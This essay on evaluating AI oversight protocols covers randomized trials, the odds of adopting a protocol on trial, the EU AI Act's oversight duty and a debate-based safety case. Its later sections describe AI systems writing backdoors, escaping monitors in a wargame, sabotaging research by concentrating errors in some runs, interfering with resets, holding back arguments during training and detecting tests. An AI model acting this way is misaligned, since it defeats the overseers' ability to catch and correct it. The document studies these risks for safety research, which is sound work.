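A protocol that improves judgment on one set of tasks may not improve it on others. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed said something similar about studies of misuse, that finding no effect on one route to an attack doesn't show whether there is an effect on other routes. A trial of code review should therefore include several kinds of fault, such as security holes, wrong results and slow code. It should also include beginners and experienced engineers, and models of different strengths.

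If the laboratory only wants to know whether the protocol helps on average, including a variety of judges adds little work. Finding out whether it helps beginners more than experts is much harder, because detecting a 5-point difference between the gains of two equally sized groups takes about four times as many verdicts as detecting a 5-point gain overall. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance which comparisons it needs and treat the results of any others as suggestions for later trials.

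People with no stake in the protocol should then repeat the trial with new judges and new tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that effects in repeat studies are typically less than half as large as in the originals. If a 5-point gain turned out to be 2.5 points, a repeat with 1,090 verdicts in each group would probably miss it. The repeat should be large enough to detect the smallest gain worth having, whatever gain the first trial reported.

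The guidelines also give researchers a sentence to complete with the people and tasks studied, the AI condition, the comparison, the estimated effect with its interval, and the period. Any claim beyond that scope needs further evidence, so reviewers can easily use the sentence to spot exaggeration. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following them improves research, although many of their parts have long been used in medicine and psychology.

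### Heuer's demand and the move to real work

Heuer's demand that experiments replicate exactly how analysts use ACH has some merit, because deadlines, colleagues and managers can all change how a method works. Artner and colleagues observed that earlier experiments did not fully reproduce the conditions in intelligence agencies. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) recommended judging techniques by whether basic science makes them plausible and by how they perform in conditions "as close as possible" to those analysts face.

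It is sensible to make a trial resemble real use, but exact replication is impossible because no two offices use a technique in quite the same way. A laboratory can instead vary the conditions that seem likely to matter. If critique adds about 5 points whether judges have five minutes, 15 minutes or an hour, an office's deadlines are unlikely to change the result. If the gain disappears at five minutes, the laboratory has learned not to use critique when judges have so little time.

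In a controlled experiment, the tester has an answer key and can see whether the protocol helps people who follow it. It makes sense to run one first, because a protocol that fails under good conditions, on the kind of problem it was designed for, is seldom worth an expensive field trial. A field trial shows whether busy people keep using the protocol at work and whether it still helps when they do. Its outcomes, such as later bug fixes, arrive later and are less complete. The effect is usually smaller too. If a 10-point gain in the laboratory becomes 4 points at work because engineers often skip the critique, the field trial needs about six times as many verdicts to detect the effect.

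Paskov and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Short, controlled studies show more clearly what caused a difference, while longer studies in real settings give participants more time to share methods or use forbidden tools. Field evidence on oversight is especially scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no published work on how people could keep up with reviewing all the output of automated research.

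One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an inexpensive way to run an experiment. Companies often release new tools in phases because they can't give them to everyone at once, and they could choose at random who gets a tool first.

Suppose a company introduces critique to three groups of teams, in random order, one group a month. Critique prevents two faults per 100 code changes, and improvements in the models that write the code prevent one more each month. The table shows how many faults per 100 changes reach users, with the months when a group used critique in bold.

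| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 | **7** | **6** | **5** |
| Second group | 10 | 9 | **6** | **5** |
| Third group | 10 | 9 | 8 | **5** |

Each group averages four fewer faults after it adopts critique than before, so a before-and-after comparison would give double the true effect. Comparing groups within the same month gives the correct figure. In month 2 the first group has two fewer faults than the others, and in month 3 the first two groups have two fewer than the third. The company should not rush the schedule, because by month 4 every group uses critique and none is left for comparison.

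The number of teams matters more than the number of code changes, because with only three teams, one unusually good engineer could decide the result. If each team makes 200 changes and results within a team correlate at only 0.01, the company needs about three times as many changes as it would if the results were independent.

### How long a result stays valid

A trial measures a protocol with particular judges and particular models, and the models soon change. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the system under oversight becomes stronger than its overseer. They had up to 14 models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight:

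- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In debate, a judge has to choose the right side.
- In the backdoor game, an overseer inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour.
- In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

The researchers rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. If the overseen system's rating in a game is *d* points above the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). That is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal, 36 per cent when the system is 100 points ahead, and 9 per cent when it is 400 ahead. The researchers then estimated how skill in each game rises with general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

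The estimated chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points stronger than its overseer in general ability was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the backdoor game and 9.4 per cent in the wargame. The debate figure is barely above the 50 per cent a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates fall further for stronger systems. They also assume that oversight is divided into the most favourable number of steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80 per cent chance each would all succeed only 51 per cent of the time.

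These percentages are rough. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 is larger than any the researchers tested. They ran most of the games between February and April 2025, using models that are now old. The models were playing roles, and another model decided whether the AI in the wargame had escaped.

In debate, stronger judges generally did better, while stronger debaters gained little. In the backdoor game, general ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. A laboratory therefore can't assume that every protocol will become outdated at the same rate. The change that matters most may be a new judge for debate and a new code-writing model for code review.

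Trial results should probably expire when the gap in ability between system and judge changes, not on a fixed date. If model judges improve along with the models they oversee, an old result may hold for some time. Human judges improve much more slowly, so the original trial resembles their situation less with each new generation of models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a similar rule for studies of whether AI helps people build weapons, which it would repeat after significant advances in capability but not after every minor update. A laboratory that adopts this rule should define "significant" beforehand, for example as a 5-point rise in the new model's accuracy on a private set of tasks.

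Repeating the whole trial is fairly easy with model judges, but with people it means recruiting a new group each time, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. Another noted that people's skill with AI can change noticeably in six months, so the laboratory needs a new control group as well.

Between full trials, a small check can catch a large decline in accuracy. If judges using the protocol used to be right 80 per cent of the time, a check of 200 independent verdicts on the new model's answers would detect a fall to 70 per cent about nine times in ten, but a fall to 75 per cent less than half the time. A protocol could therefore lose its whole 5-point gain and still pass the check.

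## Deciding whether to adopt, adopt on trial or wait

A test large enough to show whether a protocol works can take months, and the AI systems that need checking are usually running already. A laboratory can adopt the protocol permanently, wait for the result, or adopt it on trial, which means setting the conditions for withdrawing it and then using it while testing it.

### Reasons to adopt early

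If a protocol works, delaying it lets through mistakes it would have caught. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, warns that the gap between what AI systems can do and the measures that limit their risks is growing fast. That is a good reason to look for safeguards quickly, but it supports adopting a particular protocol only if that protocol has a reasonable chance of working. A growing gap also makes a misleading protocol more harmful, because people will rely on it to check more dangerous systems.

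An organisation that adopts a protocol learns practical things, such as whether critiques arrive in time and whether engineers understand them, and supporters can cite this as another reason to adopt. But it learns little about accuracy unless somebody compares the protocol's verdicts with the right answers. US intelligence agencies used structured techniques for years without routinely making that comparison.

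A protocol also produces written records, whose value depends on what people write down. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on evidence for AI oversight, argues that a log can meet legal record-keeping rules and still fail to support oversight.

 

Suppose the log for the file-opening program records that an engineer opened the critique at 2.02 and approved the program at 2.05. An investigator couldn't tell from this whether the engineer tried the path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt". A company that wants an audit trail could log the tests its engineers already run, without adopting critique.

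### "Better than nothing"

An imperfect check can be worse than none. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, predicted other people's scores on a mathematics test from short profiles, with optional help from a statistical model or from human estimates. Adding a human monitor made the students more willing to use the automated decisions and made those decisions less accurate.

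Human oversight can make decisions less accurate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an invented medical system, DocBot, that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly, while doctors diagnose 80 per cent correctly. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the two make unrelated mistakes, they will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and DocBot will be right on 18 of those. A doctor who overrides DocBot at every disagreement lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. Oversight helps only if the doctor can tell which eight of the disputed diagnoses DocBot got wrong. *Human oversight of AI* also says that evidence for human oversight reducing AI risks is limited, and that a human presence may simply make people feel better about using the system.

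A manager who believes that critique catches most faults may let a model change more sensitive code. A protocol can therefore lead to worse accidents even if it has no effect on any single verdict.

When staff have other ways to spend their time, critique should be compared with those uses rather than with doing nothing. Adding six minutes of critique to each of 1,000 reviews takes 100 hours. Engineers who find one fault for every two hours of ordinary testing would have found 50 faults in that time, so critique is the better use of their time only if it prevents more harm than those faults would have done.

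A protocol adopted on trial is also difficult to withdraw. By the time the trial ends, staff have learned the procedure and managers may have described it to customers. Whoever removes it risks being blamed for the next accident, even if the protocol never prevented one. A laboratory can roughly estimate how likely it is to keep a failed protocol by counting how many safeguards it has dropped after they failed a test.

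### Whether several unproven protocols add up

A laboratory might doubt each protocol but hope that several together will be reliable, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the reliability of this approach depends heavily on whether the layers fail together. If ten layers each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they always fail together.

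Even an unlikely shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of having several layers. Suppose one kind of error has a 2 per cent chance of occurring and defeats all ten layers at once, while their other failures are independent. The chance that all ten fail is then about 2 per cent, which is 200 million times the chance if all their failures were independent.

Dung and Mai assessed seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail. The table covers three of the techniques: training a model on another AI's feedback, debate, and representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.

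| Condition | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra expense | Holds up | Unclear | Holds up |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
| The model pretends to share its developers' aims | May fail | Holds up | May fail |
| AI systems collude | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
| Narrow training causes wide misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
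| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Holds up |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | May fail | May fail | May fail |

By this account, a laboratory that already trains on AI feedback would remove only one of six weaknesses by adding debate. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, with only the last condition threatening both. (At one point in their discussion, Dung and Mai treat that condition as a weakness of debate alone, which contradicts their own table.)

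These are judgments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Their view that debate works even with a deceptive model relies on formal results about ideal debates. Real debates can fall well short of that ideal. For example, the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained were long-winded.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study that measured how much failures overlap in programs written by AI models. Across twelve models and 224 programming problems, programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five programs captured less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. For example, if each program were right 80 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time with independent failures, but less than about 87 per cent with less than half of that gain. *Builder, Defender,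 Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so buying a critic from a different company may add less protection each year.

Independence also increases false alarms. If any one of five layers can reject a program, and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound programs, independent layers together reject 23 per cent of them. Engineers who see that many false alarms may stop reading them.

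A laboratory can directly measure how often ordinary review and critique miss the same faults. Suppose it plants 200 faults and each method misses 40. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same eight or so faults. If both miss the same 30, adding critique reduces the missed faults only from 40 to 30, and the laboratory should judge critique by those ten extra catches.

### A worked decision

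Suppose a protocol is worth +10 over a year if it helps, −1 if it does nothing and −6 if it misleads judges. The units could be hundreds of hours of engineers' time. The laboratory puts the chances of these outcomes at 30, 50 and 20 per cent. The expected value of adopting the protocol permanently is then 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.3.

The laboratory could instead wait a quarter of a year for a trial that costs 0.2 and shows with certainty whether the protocol helps. If it does, the laboratory would use it for the remaining three quarters. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × 7.5 − 0.2, or 2.05.

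Adopting during the trial adds a quarter of 1.3, or 0.325, for a total of 2.375. That figure assumes the laboratory drops a protocol that fails. A failed protocol that stays for the other three quarters has an expected cost of 0.75 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 6), or 1.275. If *q* is the chance that a failed protocol stays, adoption on trial is worth

2.375 − 1.275*q*.

Waiting is better once *q* exceeds 0.325/1.275, or about one in four. The table repeats the calculation for other chances that the protocol helps, keeping the two bad outcomes in the same five-to-two ratio.

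| Chance that it helps | Adopt for good | Wait | Adopt on trial, always dropping failures | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1% |
| 30% | 1.30 | 2.05 | 2.38 | 25% |
| 40% | 2.54 | 2.80 | 3.44 | 58% |
| 50% | 3.79 | 3.55 | 4.50 | Never |

If the chance that a protocol improves judgment is below about 20 per cent, waiting is better even if the laboratory is certain to drop the protocol should it fail, because a quarter of use does more harm than good on average.

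Real trials give less certain results. Suppose the trial misses one helpful protocol in five and passes one bad protocol in 20. With the original odds, waiting is worth about 1.54 and adoption on trial is worth up to 1.86, so both are still better than adopting permanently.

The example also assumes that the trial is separate, perhaps using old programs, while everyone uses the protocol at work. If half the staff work without it as a comparison group, early use yields only half of the 0.325. If a failed protocol then spreads to everyone, waiting becomes better once *q* exceeds about 13 per cent.

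### How far the analysts' record should set the odds

The decision depends heavily on how likely the protocol is to help, and the record of structured analytic techniques offers some evidence about that. Their designers, like those of oversight protocols, proposed sensible remedies for real weaknesses. Yet most of the British analysts who learned one technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, ignored its central rule, and the trained group's answers were no better. People who judge AI output could easily ignore a protocol's rules too, so this record deserves most weight when the judge is a person.

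It deserves less when the judge is a model, because a laboratory can change one instruction and repeat the test the same week. That makes a failure easier to find and fix, but it doesn't make a protocol more likely to work the first time, so it is a reason to test rather than skip testing.

A laboratory should, however, use lower odds for a protocol whose verdicts will serve as the reward in training, because the model can learn to exploit the judge.

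A laboratory's estimate of a new protocol's chance of success depends on how much weight it gives the analysts' record. Suppose, for illustration, that the record suggests one technique in four improves accuracy. If the laboratory treats the record as equal to four cases, it starts with one success in four. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models, three of which gained from debate. Adding these gives four successes in nine, or 44 per cent. If the laboratory treats the record as equal to 20 cases, the same evidence gives eight in 25, or 32 per cent. Both figures are probably too high for a new protocol, because the five pairings shared researchers, prompts and kinds of task, and so count for less than five separate cases.

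Rapid replacement of models changes the value of waiting as well as the odds. If a new model will make the protocol obsolete after six months, a three-month wait uses up half its useful life. In the worked example, adopting for good is then worth 0.65, waiting 0.55 and adoption on trial up to 0.875. Waiting beats adoption on trial only if *q* exceeds about 76 per cent. This assumes that the protocol ends when the old model is replaced. If a law would keep a failed protocol in place for ten years, waiting beats adoption on trial once *q* exceeds 2 per cent. A regulator therefore has much more reason to wait than a laboratory that can change its procedures in an afternoon.

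### The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act

European law already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

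The article sets no test of whether overseers catch errors. For instance, if each person wrongly confirmed one in ten false matches and their mistakes were independent, its two-person rule would reduce the share of false matches confirmed from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because a stranger who closely resembles the suspect is likely to fool both people.

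Regulators can still make use of the word "effectively". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reads it as demanding more than a person's presence, but notes that it is hard to set a threshold when nobody has a true standard for "safe enough". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a multidisciplinary research seminar, defines oversight as effective if it makes harms rarer and less severe. A company could satisfy every item in Article 14 without measuring those outcomes.

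The clause on automation bias is even weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much either, just as simply telling readers to be fair did not help them in the 1984 experiment on capital punishment.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety laws. A system model already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without new obligations as long as its design does not change. Legislators attributed the postponement to delays in preparing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. They did not mention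 a lack of evidence that oversight works.

A European standard on human oversight is being drafted. The German edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. To save time, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed some AI standards to skip the final vote after a favourable consultation, with comments held over for the next version. If the oversight standard takes that route, a request for a test of effectiveness could come too late to change the first edition.

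Companies can use the delay to run their own trials. An employer that screens job applications with AI could mix in 200 old applications whose right outcome it knows, including 40 for which the system's recommendation is wrong. It could then count how many of the 40 wrong recommendations its overseers reverse, and how many of the 160 correct ones.

### Green's criticism of oversight duties

Ben Green made the general case against requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies assume, without good evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. They then make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for mistakes from the agencies and companies that chose the algorithms to the staff who operate them.

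Green would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the algorithm. Before adopting it, an agency would have to show in experiments that the proposed oversight works, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who would do the job. It would also have to monitor the results after adoption. Green was writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but the final article also requires oversight without requiring tests of whether it works.

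In the worked example, a laboratory that waits keeps using its AI system without the protocol, whereas under Green's rule, an agency that can't show its oversight works doesn't use the algorithm at all. The rule is sensible for a system that helps decide who goes to prison, where an error does grave harm and the older procedure is still available. It is less persuasive for a system that already makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, because people suffer from the officials' mistakes while the agency collects evidence.

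American policymakers are still moving towards the duties he criticised. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current public-sector rules, from a White House policy framework to new state laws.

### A safety case that marks its missing evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at UK AISI, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate, and which parts nobody can yet show.

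Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, delivers something like a research paper, and is then reset. The developer trains it by debate beforehand and continues to do so during use. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent has learned to play the debate game well.
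2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. Continued training keeps that share small during use.
4. So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The last step depends heavily on the others, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a run involves 1,000 actions, and sabotage requires at least ten bad ones. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of at least ten in one run is about one in nine million when 0.1 per cent of actions are bad, and more than half when 1 per cent are.

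However, a scheming agent would concentrate its errors in some runs. Over 1,000 runs, an error rate of 0.1 per cent allows 1,000 bad actions, enough for ten in each of 100 runs. UK AISI relies on resetting the data centre to prevent the agent from coordinating across runs, but acknowledges that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

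The gaps in the first two steps are larger. A debater might deliberately avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. The sketch also requires debates whose results don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities the debaters assign, but UK AISI's diagram leaves the box for evidence of this blank. UK AISI expects the accuracy of the human judgments behind the training to be among the hardest parts to establish.

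Buhl and colleagues conclude that no strong argument of this kind is possible yet. They also noted in 2025 that debate's gains in accuracy had not carried over from tasks where the text is hidden from the judge to questions where the judge sees nearly everything. Later experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues have partly filled that gap, but neither set shows that a model isn't holding back arguments in training.

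The hope is that several independent arguments, each flawed, could together make a decent case. The calculation about layers applies here too, because evidence from tests of a model's behaviour and evidence from debate could both fail if the model detects that it is being tested.

The sketch is still a better basis for a decision than a general endorsement of debate, because a developer can see which missing result would change the conclusion. But it could also become what Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn of in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as "paper safety", a safety case that merely confirms a decision someone has already made. Engineers in older industries keep a safety case up to date from a system's first design until its retirement, and Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for concentrating on its release.

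### Terms for adoption on trial

Adoption on trial is better than waiting only if the laboratory will really drop a protocol that fails, so it should write down the terms before anyone starts using it. A company that wants to try critique on its code reviews might choose these:

| Term | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Scope | Routine code changes, with one fixed version of the critic. Login and payment code keeps its existing checks. |
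| Comparison group | A computer randomly picks 207 of 414 engineers to review without critique. |
| Threshold | Engineers with critique are right at least 3.5 percentage points more often on programs with known faults or known to be sound, and approve no larger a share of the faulty ones. |
| Review date | Three months after the start, or sooner if the company replaces the critic or the model that writes the code. |
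| Withdrawal | The head of quality assurance, who did not propose critique, decides. Critique stops on the review date unless that person renews it in writing. |

The 3.5-point threshold is lower than the 5-point gain the company hopes for because chance affects the result. If each engineer judges ten programs and the assumptions in the earlier sample-size calculation hold, a protocol with a true gain of 5 points will reach the threshold about 80 per cent of the time, and a useless one about 3 per cent. The condition on faulty programs makes both somewhat less likely to pass.

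Making critique stop by default can change whether the company should start now or wait. Suppose a failed protocol would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving if someone had to argue for removing it, and a 10 per cent chance if someone had to argue for keeping it. In the worked example, adoption on trial is worth about 1.87 under the first arrangement and 2.25 under the second. Waiting is worth 2.05, so the company should start now only under the second arrangement.

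The head of quality assurance also needs the power to stop the trial early if critique is doing serious harm. The company could check the figures once, halfway through, and stop if engineers with critique are at least 8 points less accurate than those without it. A harmless protocol would almost never trigger that rule, while one that lowers accuracy by 10 points would trigger it about three times in four. Checking every week and stopping at the first bad figure would end many useful trials by chance.

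A regulator can adopt a requirement on trial by giving it an expiry date and letting some randomly chosen companies start later. It should also say in advance who will collect the results, because companies that have paid to comply and officials who wrote the rule both have reasons to report that it works.
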